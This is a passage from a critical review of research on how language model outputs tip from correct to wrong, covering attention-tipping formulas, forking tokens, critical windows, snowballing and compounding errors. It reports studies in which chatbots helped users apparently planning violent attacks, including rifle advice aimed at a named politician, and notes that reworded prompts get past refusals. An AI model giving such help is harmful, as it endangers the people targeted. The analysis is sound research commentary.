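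Johnson and Huo simulated a delayed tip in one complete layer and found that most runs tipped one step later than with attention alone. They conclude that the rest of the layer hardly matters. But when they added the parts separately, the residual connection alone moved the tip from step 4 to step 2, and rescaling the vectors then cancelled this change. These two sizeable effects might not offset each other in a trained model.

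For *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson ran GPT-2 on 360 prompts and, in one layer at a time, made every token attend only to itself. They looked at how the output fell into repeating cycles. The intervention changed the cycles least in layers where attention was already concentrated on a few tokens. In layers where attention was spread widely, it often made the model repeat a single token. This is direct evidence that attention influences repetition, and similar interventions in other models gave broadly the same pattern. The experiment didn't measure whether the text was true.

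The May paper's temperature test has the same limitation. Johnson and Huo gave Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from Meta, a flat-Earth prompt at many temperatures. They sorted the outputs by how repetitive or erratic they were, based on how similar the sentences looked. As the temperature rose, Llama's output went back to repeating itself at around 0.3 to 0.4 before becoming erratic again. Johnson and Huo's equations allow for this return. But a model can repeat a true sentence as easily as a false one, so the pattern doesn't show when wrong content begins.

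### Commercial chatbots

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the internal states of their chatbots, so outsiders can't calculate G and W for them. Johnson and Huo instead compare the formula with two studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

According to Johnson and Huo, researchers in the group's 2025 study *Fake Friend* sent each of 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times and found harmful content in 53 percent of the 1,200 responses. The rate was 44 percent for self-harm, 50 percent for substance abuse and 66 percent for eating disorders.

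Johnson and Huo match four features of these results to parts of the formula. Harm rates differ between topics, as expected if each topic has its own G and W. Small changes to the prompt can get past the chatbot's refusal, which in the formula corresponds to added content that pushes n* to zero. Harmful responses become more severe as they go on, which fits the idea that W reinforces itself. The same prompt can also lead to different outcomes, which they expect when G and W are nearly tied.

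*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* argues that these are not generic properties of language models, since each follows from a distinct part of the formula. But other explanations predict them too. If a company has trained its chatbot more thoroughly on self-harm than on eating disorders, harm rates will differ between those topics. Random sampling varies the outcomes of any model, and small changes to a prompt can get past a safeguard that learned to recognise particular wording. A harmful response may grow more severe because the model is carrying out the request. The formula is therefore compatible with the study, but the study doesn't favour it over these alternatives.

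In one numerical comparison, Johnson and Huo took eight case-study prompts from *Fake Friend* and calculated whether each favoured G or W in Pythia-12B. All eight gave the predicted sign, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if each sign were decided by a coin toss. But Pythia-12B is a different model from ChatGPT-4o, and the result would be more informative if prompts that ChatGPT-4o handled safely had given the opposite sign.

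The group's 2026 study, *Killer Apps*, tested ten chatbots with conversations in which a user appeared to be planning a violent attack. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. The share of harmful responses ranged from 31 percent for Claude to 100 percent for Perplexity, with Meta AI at 97 percent. Johnson and Huo attribute these results to the same competition for attention in systems from ten companies.

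The differences between the companies seem just as important. If every system has the same underlying mechanism but some give harmful responses three times as often as others, then training and safeguards have a large effect. Johnson and Huo partly agree, pointing out that Claude tried to discourage the user in 76 percent of its responses and saying that intervention by the company can work. But they think safety training changes the positions of G and W and can't remove the competition between them, so a new kind of prompt may bring the problem back.

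Harmful content can also be accurate. In one conversation from *Killer Apps*, DeepSeek-V3 ended up giving practical advice on long-range rifles for use against a named politician. Johnson and Huo's category of undesirable behaviour includes such advice, but if the advice is accurate, the response hasn't tipped from correct to wrong.

### The Stanford chat logs

Their largest dataset comes from researchers at Stanford, who collected chat logs from 19 people who said they had suffered psychological harm. The "Delusional Spirals" corpus, as Johnson and Huo call it, became public in March 2026. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from 3,278 conversations, using Stanford's labels to mark each message as undesirable or not. They then estimated how well three things predicted an undesirable reply:

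| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.727 | 3.478 to 6.424 |
| Whether the user's last message was undesirable | 2.704 | 1.749 to 4.181 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.036 | 0.917 to 1.170 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. An odds ratio of 4.727 would raise a 10 percent chance of an undesirable reply to about 34 percent.

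Johnson and Huo argue that only an account like theirs fits this order. If chatbots just got worse in long conversations, length should matter. If they reacted only to the latest message, that message should matter most. If conversations just stuck to a topic, the first two numbers should be about equal.

The size of an odds ratio depends on the predictor's unit of measurement. The odds ratio for length, for example, would be larger per thousand messages than per message. The other two predictors, the share of earlier content that was undesirable and a yes-or-no label, have different units, so ranking the three odds ratios means little unless the predictors are on a comparable scale. The analysis also holds that share fixed, which would hide part of the effect of length if long conversations do harm by letting undesirable content build up.

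Ordinary imitation of context would produce much the same pattern. A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so when most of a conversation treats a delusion as true, the reply is likely to do the same. The whole conversation is stronger evidence of what fits than the last message is, while its length alone is no evidence. This explanation doesn't depend on a tipping number or any particular relation between G·W and G·G. It may describe the same process as Johnson and Huo's theory, since attention is how the model uses its context, but even then the data can't show that their formula describes that process correctly.

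Stable differences between users could also contribute. Someone in crisis may bring up the same beliefs day after day, and the chatbot may respond similarly each time. The share of earlier undesirable content would then partly reflect who the user is. Johnson and Huo adjust for messages from the same person being related, which widens the margins of error. That adjustment doesn't separate changes within a conversation from differences between people, and with only 19 people it can still understate the uncertainty.

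In a better test of this, they shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation and compared the result with the real order. Undesirable replies followed one another more often in the real order, which a user's fixed traits can't explain. But a change of topic halfway through could explain it, because undesirable replies would then cluster in one half.

The effect is also modest. On a scale where 1 means each reply perfectly predicts the next, the real conversations scored 0.09 and the shuffled ones −0.07. Johnson and Huo emphasise that the gap is 37 times the normal variation between shuffles, but a very large dataset can make even a weak tendency stand out this clearly. A score of 0.09 is far from the simplest version of their theory, in which output stays wrong permanently once it has tipped.

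Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression uses message labels and doesn't directly test the vectors inside a model. It also treats each chatbot message as a single unit, so it can't detect a shift within a message. The data concern how harmful content persists over a conversation, not when a correct response becomes wrong.

### Did the formula predict the Stanford results in advance?

In May 2026, Johnson and Huo described the Stanford results as confirming predictions they had posted eleven months earlier. Their first paper appeared on 29 April 2025 and the Stanford paper on 17 March 2026, so the interval is about right. The three predictions they list are that a larger share of earlier undesirable content should bring the tip closer, that an undesirable message from the user should act as a strong trigger, and that undesirable output should continue once it starts.

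Johnson and Huo include only the last of these in the main text of their April 2025 paper, where it concerns a single response to a harmless prompt. They don't discuss a user's later messages or the share of earlier replies that were harmful. In August 2025, they still described the problem as output that tips "mid-response".

The formula applies to a prompt of any length and content, so one can extend it to conversations by treating everything said so far as the prompt. Bad content in the prompt then lowers n*, as the first two predictions require. But this extension is an additional step that requires deciding how to measure the result, and Johnson and Huo spelled out the version for conversations only later.

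The extension doesn't clearly predict that length is irrelevant, either, because the April formula adds up the contributions of all the items in the prompt. If a conversation that favours good content doubles in length with the same mixture of items, n* doubles and the tip should come later. The May paper avoids this in its main calculation by averaging over the conversation instead. The April formula is consistent with some of the Stanford findings, but Johnson and Huo worked out the connection afterwards.

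## The view that a few tokens decide the answer

Suppose someone asks a language model who the British head of state is, and the model starts by working out the date. If it writes "The current year is 2021", it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes 2024, it will probably name King Charles. Most of the other words could vary without changing the answer.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce *forking tokens*, which are tokens where a likely alternative would change the final answer. The alternative has to be likely because forcing a word like "coconut" into a sentence could derail any response, but the model would almost never write it there on its own.

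On this view, a response turns from correct to wrong when the model picks the wrong token at a point where that choice decides the answer. Unlike Johnson and Huo's formula, this view doesn't require good content to build up first, so the change could come after five tokens or five hundred.

### Finding the forks in a response

Bigelow and colleagues looked for forks in responses from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2024. Their method has four steps:

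1. The model writes one response under greedy decoding.
2. At each token, they list up to ten tokens that the model could have written there, each with a probability of at least 5 percent.
3. The model continues the response 30 times from each of these tokens.
4. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracts the final answer from each continuation.

This gives a distribution of final answers for every position in the response. Suppose the model can write one of two tokens at some point, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If 90 percent of the continuations from the first token end in answer X, as do 20 percent of those from the second, then X's share of the final answers before this token is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Once the model writes the first token, the share of X jumps to about 0.9.

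Bigelow and colleagues then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution, which they call change points. They counted a response only if the statistical model was at least 90 percent confident that it contained one. Analysing a single response took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars, so they used only 30 questions per task:

| Task | Responses with a change point |
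|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| Maths word problems | 27% |
| Writing a short story with a given ending | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

One of the responses is close to a textbook example of a single token tipping the answer. The model was asked to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Through the first 33 tokens, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The next token was "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but is five years older. That token was therefore both the fork and the onset of the error. The model then also credited Sara with a film she wasn't in.

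Other forks occur at tokens that a reader of the finished text would have no reason to suspect. In a maths word problem, the final answer depended on whether the model followed "weekly consumption" with an opening parenthesis or with the word "by". The parenthesis led most often to $3,528 and "by" to $504, both of which are wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most common one at the start of the response, but it had disappeared by then.

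The percentages in the table count changes in any direction, including from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another, so they don't measure how often responses turn from correct to wrong. Some of the changes also come right at the end. In the last-letter task, the distribution often stayed uncertain until the model wrote out its answer, then concentrated on that answer. This would happen if the model had no settled answer until it had to give one, and it doesn't mean that a correct response went wrong.

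The method also has technical problems. The statistical model tended to find changes in stable responses, so Bigelow and colleagues adjusted its noise settings by hand. Their formula also weights each sampled continuation by its probability, although probable continuations already appear more often in the samples. Counting the probability twice gives a few continuations extra influence and may make some changes look sharper than they are.

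A second analysis estimated how likely a response is to reach its end without meeting a token that would send it toward a different answer. With a 2 percent risk at each token, only 13 percent of responses would get through 100 tokens. Bigelow and colleagues report average survival rates of 13 to 33 percent, depending on the task. These rates don't measure the share of real runs that would keep their answer. The rate for the coin task was only 20 percent, yet its answer was usually settled from the first token, which couldn't be true if four in five runs ended with a different answer.

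### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a general theory of why the outcome changes so suddenly, which makes no assumptions about attention. It treats the responses a model could write to a prompt as a mixture of kinds, such as right and wrong ones. As the model writes, the text so far rules out some of these kinds.

A *critical window* is a stretch of the response in which the possible responses narrow from a broader group to a smaller one. Up to the start of the window, responses in the smaller group look almost the same as those in the broader group. By its end, they are almost impossible to confuse with any other responses.

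For the false biography of Lise Meitner, the broader group could be all the biographies of Meitner that the model might write, and the narrower group those that mention the invented memoir. If someone cuts off a biography in the narrower group before the window, the remaining text still makes clear that it is about Meitner but no longer sets it apart from the model's other biographies of her. If the model then continues from that text, the main theorem implies that the new versions will mention the memoir about as often as the model's Meitner biographies do in general.

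The theorem also limits the error of this approximation in terms of $\epsilon$, the largest difference in probability between the two groups' openings. If the broader group makes up at least half of all responses, and its openings are different enough from the rest, the error is at most $\epsilon(1 + 1/\sqrt{2})$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, each outcome's probability is off by at most about 8.5 percentage points.

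However, the theorem doesn't imply that critical windows are short, or that every response has one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of solving a maths problem, in which a strong solver and a weak solver each take random steps towards or away from the solution. The more alike the two solvers are, the longer it takes to tell them apart. Halving the difference between them makes the window about four times as long.

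The mathematics behind this is Bayes' rule, which says how much each new token should change the odds. Suppose that, given the text so far, the right course is favoured 9 to 1, which is a 90 percent chance. The model then writes a token that is 30 times likelier on the wrong course than on the right one. The new odds are

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{30} = \frac{9}{30},$$

so the chance of the right course is 9/39, or about 23 percent. One token has turned a likely success into a likely failure.

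Ten tokens that are each 1.4 times more likely on the wrong course would have almost the same effect, because 1.4 to the tenth power is about 29. The theory therefore allows for both a sudden turn and a gradual one over a sentence or two, and only measurements can show which is more common.

The example also shows that when the model samples at temperature 1, forks determine which runs fail without changing how many do. Suppose the model writes the damaging token 1 percent of the time on the right course and 30 percent of the time on the wrong one. The token then appears in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 percent of runs. In the other 96.1 percent, the chance of the right course rises from 90 to about 93 percent, but the average over all runs stays at exactly 90. Greedy decoding doesn't preserve this average, because the model takes only the most probable branch.

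### Testing for critical windows

Li and colleagues first tested the theory on text where they knew when the model would make each choice. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, fill in five blanks, such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship." They then cut the output at different points and let the model continue, using 10,000 runs in total. The chance of getting the same answers again jumped where the model wrote each choice, as the theory predicts. This confirms that the method works, but any sensible theory would predict jumps at choices this explicit.

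In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5-7B) give step-by-step answers to 400 questions from each of seven maths, science and reasoning benchmarks. They cut each response at a series of points and had the model continue 100 times from each one. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next.

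On MATH, a set of competition problems, they found such jumps in 42 percent of Llama's responses, 30 percent of Phi's and 17 percent of Qwen's. On MATH, responses with jumps were 36 to 46 percentage points less accurate than those without. The largest gap was 73 points, for Llama on easy science questions, and the smallest was 3 points, for Qwen on a set of maths word problems.

This link between critical windows and errors doesn't show that the windows cause the errors, because hard questions could produce both. On easy questions, a model's chance of reaching the correct answer is usually high from the start, so it can't jump by 50 percentage points. Responses with critical windows will therefore come mostly from harder questions, where errors are more common. Comparing several responses to the same question would hold difficulty constant.

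One example from Li and colleagues also shows that critical windows are hard to interpret. The problem asks for the first term of an arithmetic sequence in which the first term equals the third minus the second, and the fourth term is 8. The sequence is 2, 4, 6, 8, so the answer is 2. Phi-3 got the third term by adding the common difference to the second term twice instead of once, and answered 16/5. Li and colleagues say the correct formula first appears in this response's critical window, but the response is wrong. A jump shows that the model has settled on an answer, but someone still has to read the text to find out whether that was a mistake.

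### The first token of an answer

The *commitment step* is the step at which a model produces the first token of its answer. When the model gives a short answer straight away, this is the first step of the response, which makes it easy to study.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in open Qwen and Llama models, using short factual questions and greedy decoding. Nine of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. For each question, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted name for the correct answer. If the total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong, they called it a *commitment failure*.

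In the nine tuned models, 16 to 47 percent of the wrong answers were commitment failures. The share grew with model size, as these six models show:

| Model | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Failures in which the first token didn't fit, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
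| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

In about 80 percent of the commitment failures, the first token fit the correct answer, but the model then continued with a different one. For example, it might write "Adam Levine" when the answer is "Adam Smith". In the other 20 percent, the first token already belonged to a different answer.

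In these short answers, no correct stretch comes before the error, so they aren't tips. But a model makes the same kind of choice in the middle of a longer response whenever it has to supply a name, date or title.

Yeom and colleagues suggest that a model can choose a wrong token because it divides its probability among several ways of writing the right answer. In one case, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its possible first tokens had a total probability of about 0.50, including 0.24 for "Saint", 0.13 for "C" and 0.12 for "St". Greedy decoding instead chose "Mos", which begins "Moscow", because its probability of 0.31 was higher than that of any other single token.

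This explanation works best for small models and for base models, which haven't had instruction tuning. In the tuned Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the most probable correct token typically held about 98 percent of the correct answer's total probability, so little was split among other correct tokens. Yeom and colleagues compared this model's wrong first tokens with correct answers, using only cases where the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. The most probable correct token averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. But the totals were about 0.26 and 0.79, so the failures had less probability on the correct answer to begin with.

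A more direct test was to add up the probabilities of different spellings before choosing a token. This corrected about 6 or 7 percent of the wrong first tokens in the two largest base models, but only about 2 percent in their tuned versions. For the tuned Llama 70B, that was roughly 4 of 170 errors.

Instruction tuning has a clearer effect on the probability a model gives its wrong first token. The average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. It stayed near 0.30 in most of the base models. When a tuned model starts on a wrong answer, asking again is therefore less likely to produce a different answer.

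However, tuning doesn't seem to explain why commitment failures become more common as models grow. They made up 42 percent of the wrong answers from the 72B Qwen base model and 41 percent of those from its tuned version. For Llama 70B, the figures were 40 percent for the base model and 47 percent for the tuned version.

### Did the model know the answer?

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". The 47 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a token like "Adam" can begin many names.

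Suppose the correct answer is "Adam Smith" and a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.5. After "Adam", it gives "Levine" 0.9 and "Smith" 0.1. Yeom and colleagues would record a probability of 0.5 for the correct answer, but the model's probability of writing "Adam Smith" is only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the correct answer from a wrong one that starts with the same token.

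One could test whether a model knows a name by giving it the right first token and seeing whether it completes the name correctly. In 80 percent of the commitment failures, the model in effect failed this test, because it wrote a fitting first token by itself and still went on to the wrong answer. These failures are poor evidence that the model knew the right answer and only chose the wrong first token, though they don't prove that it had never learned the answer.

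The cases in which the first token didn't fit are more convincing, though they make up only 3 to 10 percent of all wrong answers. They would be the best cases for the test, since the model hasn't yet been given the right first token. Even in these cases, part of the probability on "Saint" may be for another saint's name.

I also doubt that all the answers marked wrong were wrong. In the two largest tuned models, about two thirds of the commitment failures matched an accepted name for at least two tokens. Yeom and colleagues give as examples "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington" and "New York Times" for "New York". But they grade by substring matching, which normally accepts any answer that contains an accepted name, so it should have accepted both. Either the grading worked differently or these examples didn't come from the data. Some of the real cases could be correct answers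 in a form missing from the list of accepted names. People would need to read a sample to find out.

### Longer answers and reasoning

Answering in full sentences is closer to the situation in which tips occur, so Yeom and colleagues had the 9B Qwen model answer 500 questions that way and looked at the point where it named its answer. Their main text reports that even when the model was wrong, the possible first tokens of the correct answer had an average total probability of 0.77 at that point. Their appendix reports that in wrong answers this probability was close to zero throughout. Until someone resolves this contradiction, we can't conclude from this experiment whether the model was usually likely to give the right answer just before it gave a wrong one.

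Yeom and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that about 20 percent of tokens are "forking tokens" in models that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues use the term differently, to mean tokens at which the model is especially uncertain about what to write next. Such a token may only decide between two ways of saying the same thing. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relation in GPT-3.5 between a token's probability and whether the final answer changed at that token. So the 20 percent is not an estimate of how many tokens decide the outcome.

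Results from GPT-3.5 and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may not apply to current reasoning models, whose long chains of reasoning give them more chances to make mistakes but also more chances to correct them.

### Does a fork explain a tip?

Resampling is an intervention, so if replacing "Mia" with "Robin" changes the final answer, the token made a difference. Because the text so far determines the model's internal state, a model that continues from a truncated response is in the same state as when it first reached that point.

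But resampling only shows how sensitive the outcome is to a token, not why the model preferred that token. In the Meitner biography, it might reveal a fork at "In 1951", after which nearly every continuation contains a false claim. The cause could be that the model has learned nothing about Meitner's life in that year, and the token would then mark where the missing knowledge starts to matter. Explaining the choice requires a method such as activation patching, which copies internal states between runs.

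Tips also happen under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, so a fork can't always be just an unlucky draw. Bigelow and colleagues partly avoid this objection, because their original responses came from greedy decoding and many of the strongest forks were tokens with a high probability. But if a fork can be the most probable token, the existence of another branch doesn't explain the tip. We still need to explain why the wrong branch had the higher score.

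A model may sometimes take the wrong branch because the right answer can begin in more than one way. Suppose 60 percent of its possible continuations lead to the right answer, Robin Tunney, half of them starting with "Robin" and half with "the actress", while the other 40 percent all start with "Mia". Greedy decoding picks "Mia", because each of the other openings has only 30 percent. In other cases, the model may favour the wrong branch because of what it learned in training or the text it has already written.

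That last possibility offers a way to test the fork view against the attention formula. Researchers could take a response with a known fork, add or remove true sentences before it, and measure again how likely each branch is. If good content pushes the model towards wrong content, as Johnson and Huo argue, adding true sentences should make the wrong branch likelier. If the model lacks a fact it needs, the added sentences should make little difference unless they supply that fact. Critical windows can't distinguish the fork view from the attention formula, because the theory behind them applies to any model that writes one token at a time.

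## How earlier errors and exhausted knowledge can turn a response wrong

Once a model chooses a wrong token, that token becomes part of the text it continues. Some researchers think this can turn one mistake into many, because the model adds false claims that support the mistake or continues error-filled text with more errors. Others think the later errors have little to do with the earlier ones. In their view, the model has already stated the facts it learned well, and the longer it writes about a subject, the more it makes claims about things it learned badly or not at all.

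### False claims that support a false answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the name *snowballing* to a pattern in which a model makes an early mistake and then backs it up with claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? (All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.)
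- Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? (The answer was always no.)
- Given this list of 12 flights, can you get from one city to another? (The answer was always no.)

Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time, and they were usually wrong. ChatGPT got 40 percent of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17 percent. A justification followed every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is actually 9,685.)

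The researchers then started a new conversation for each false claim and asked the model about it, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. The percentages may be slightly too high, because every claim was false and a model that tends to reject claims would score well.

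Snowballing explains why the model gives a false justification, but not why it makes the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake to the format, because checking whether a number is prime takes many steps but the model has to answer with its first token. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rate dropped to zero on the senator questions, at most 10 percent on the prime number questions and at most 30 percent on the flight questions.

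The direct answers are wrong from the first word, so they don't turn from correct to wrong. The step-by-step answers are more relevant because the mistake can come in the middle. In one of them, ChatGPT wrote that three flights leave city E, when only two do. It made up a flight to city C as the third, and in the next step it based the route on that flight. In a separate conversation, it could tell that the flight didn't exist. About 95 percent of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong with step-by-step prompting contained a snowballed claim.

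*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing by the associations that a model learns in training, so the model doesn't need any desire to be consistent. A false statement in the text makes a false continuation more likely, much as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

### Errors that lead to unrelated errors

An error may also make logically unrelated errors more likely later in the response. During training, a model mostly learns to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. If errors didn't affect one another, the total error would grow in proportion to the length of the text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that it grows faster.

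Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by planting errors and measuring what happened next. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly. But by turn 15, even the best one in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

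To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and controlled what share of them were wrong. They counted the model's next answer as correct if it added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise, a single early error would have made every later answer count as wrong.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history, so the length of the input had some effect. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, did worse after planted errors. Johnson and Huo found undesirable chatbot replies following one another in real conversations, but in this experiment the researchers planted the earlier errors themselves, which makes it much clearer that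 those errors were a cause of the later ones.

For the largest models in this task, a correct history was the safest one. The attention formula fits this result only if we assume that the task is one of those where good content favours more good content. If a build-up of correct content instead tended to push the models towards wrong content, a long correct history would be risky.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken the tendency to continue patterns in the text. The models also reasoned from scratch at each turn, without their earlier reasoning in the input, and did not refer back to earlier answers. Consistent with this second reason, removing older turns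 from the input also helped models without reasoning.

This protection may not apply when a single response turns wrong partway through, because a reasoning model's earlier working is still in its input and an early mistake can affect later steps. Telling models to recheck their previous total wasn't a reliable remedy. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled up their input, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

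### Do errors doom every long response?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that models that write one token at a time can't be reliable over long responses. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides use $e$ for the probability that any given token takes the response "outside of the set of correct answers". A response of $n$ tokens then stays correct with probability

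$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance of a response with no errors is about 37 percent. At 5,000 tokens, it is less than 1 percent. Better training can reduce $e$, but for any fixed $e$ above zero, a long enough response will almost certainly go wrong.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, with the same risk at every token, and that a response can never recover from an error. LeCun's slides state the independence assumption, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in an interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but considers it an open question whether real systems meet the two assumptions.

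Even a small chance of recovery changes the result a lot. Suppose a response on the wrong course has a 1 percent chance of returning to the right one at each token. With $e = 0.001$, the share of responses on the right course levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 percent.

Whether a response can recover from an early error depends on what counts as correct. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model can't roll back an early error. The wrong tokens do stay, but the model can still correct itself later and reach the right answer, which may be all that matters in a maths problem. In a biography, the false sentence remains even if the sentences after it are true. Reconsidering can also make a response wrong, as when a reasoning model abandons a correct answer. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that the problem comes from the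 training data, not from writing one token at a time.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the independence assumption. They argue that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens, such as those that state facts or logical relations, carry most of the risk. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are of this kind, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

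Concentrating the risk on a few tokens makes little difference by itself. If 50 of 1,000 tokens each have a 2 percent risk and the rest have none, the chance of a correct response is 36 percent, almost the same as before. The chance improves for longer responses because the formula also assumes that $k$, the number of risky tokens, grows more slowly than the response. If doubling the length adds only ten risky tokens, the chance falls to 30 percent, compared with 14 percent under LeCun's formula. That assumption may be realistic for a long proof that depends on a few decisions. A longer biography contains more names and dates, so its number of risky tokens probably grows about as fast as its length. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they combined existing findings and didn't fit their formula to data.

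They also argue that errors cluster, because after one important token goes wrong, the following tokens continue from the mistake. If responses of 1,000 tokens contain one wrong token on average and the errors are independent, 37 percent of the responses have none. If the errors always come in groups of ten, about 90 percent have none, but the rest have at least ten wrong tokens each. Clustering therefore leaves most responses with fewer errors than the average rate suggests, but makes the others more likely to turn wrong and stay wrong.

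### What METR's measurements add

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has data on how their success rates decline as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to each model's success rate. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* put this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the newer Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

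Longer horizons are consistent with LeCun's formula, because $e$ could have become smaller. How the success rate falls as tasks get longer is a better test. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the horizon for 50 percent success should be 3.1 times as long as the one for 80 percent. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that it was roughly five times as long.

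The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that the risk is constant, but he changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord discusses a new analysis of METR's data that lets the risk change during a task. For a task $t$ times as long as the 50 percent horizon, it gives a success rate of $0.5^{\,t^k}$. The risk is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls over time if $k$ is less than 1. For AI models, $k$ was about 0.6, and for every model it was significantly below 1. The difference is large for very long tasks:

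| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Success with constant risk (k = 1) | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

So the simplest version of the compounding-error argument underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. But this doesn't prove that models recover from their errors. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a similar curve, because most successes on long tasks would come from the easy ones. METR's tasks also let a model run programs and see what fails, which a model writing a biography from memory can't do. Ord adds that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the new one, and that the two give very different estimates for very short and very long tasks.

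When Sinha and colleagues gave GPT-5, a reasoning model, all the words at once, it could add up 2,176 numbers in one response and get the total right at least 80 percent of the time. Under LeCun's formula, this would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 made so few errors or made more and corrected them along the way.

### Running out of well-known facts

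A response can also get worse without one error causing another. If a model starts with what it knows best, the later parts will contain less reliable facts. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this explanation from error propagation and from the effect of a longer input.

In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people at different lengths, and an automatic fact checker assessed them. At 100 words, 94.5 percent of the facts were right, and at 500 words, 90.5 percent were. For 140 subjects other than people, accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. These figures are averages over whole responses, so they understate how much accuracy drops in the later text. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, about 10.5 percent of the facts in the additional 400 words of the longer biographies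 were wrong, nearly twice the 5.5 percent in the short ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tested each explanation on the biographies:

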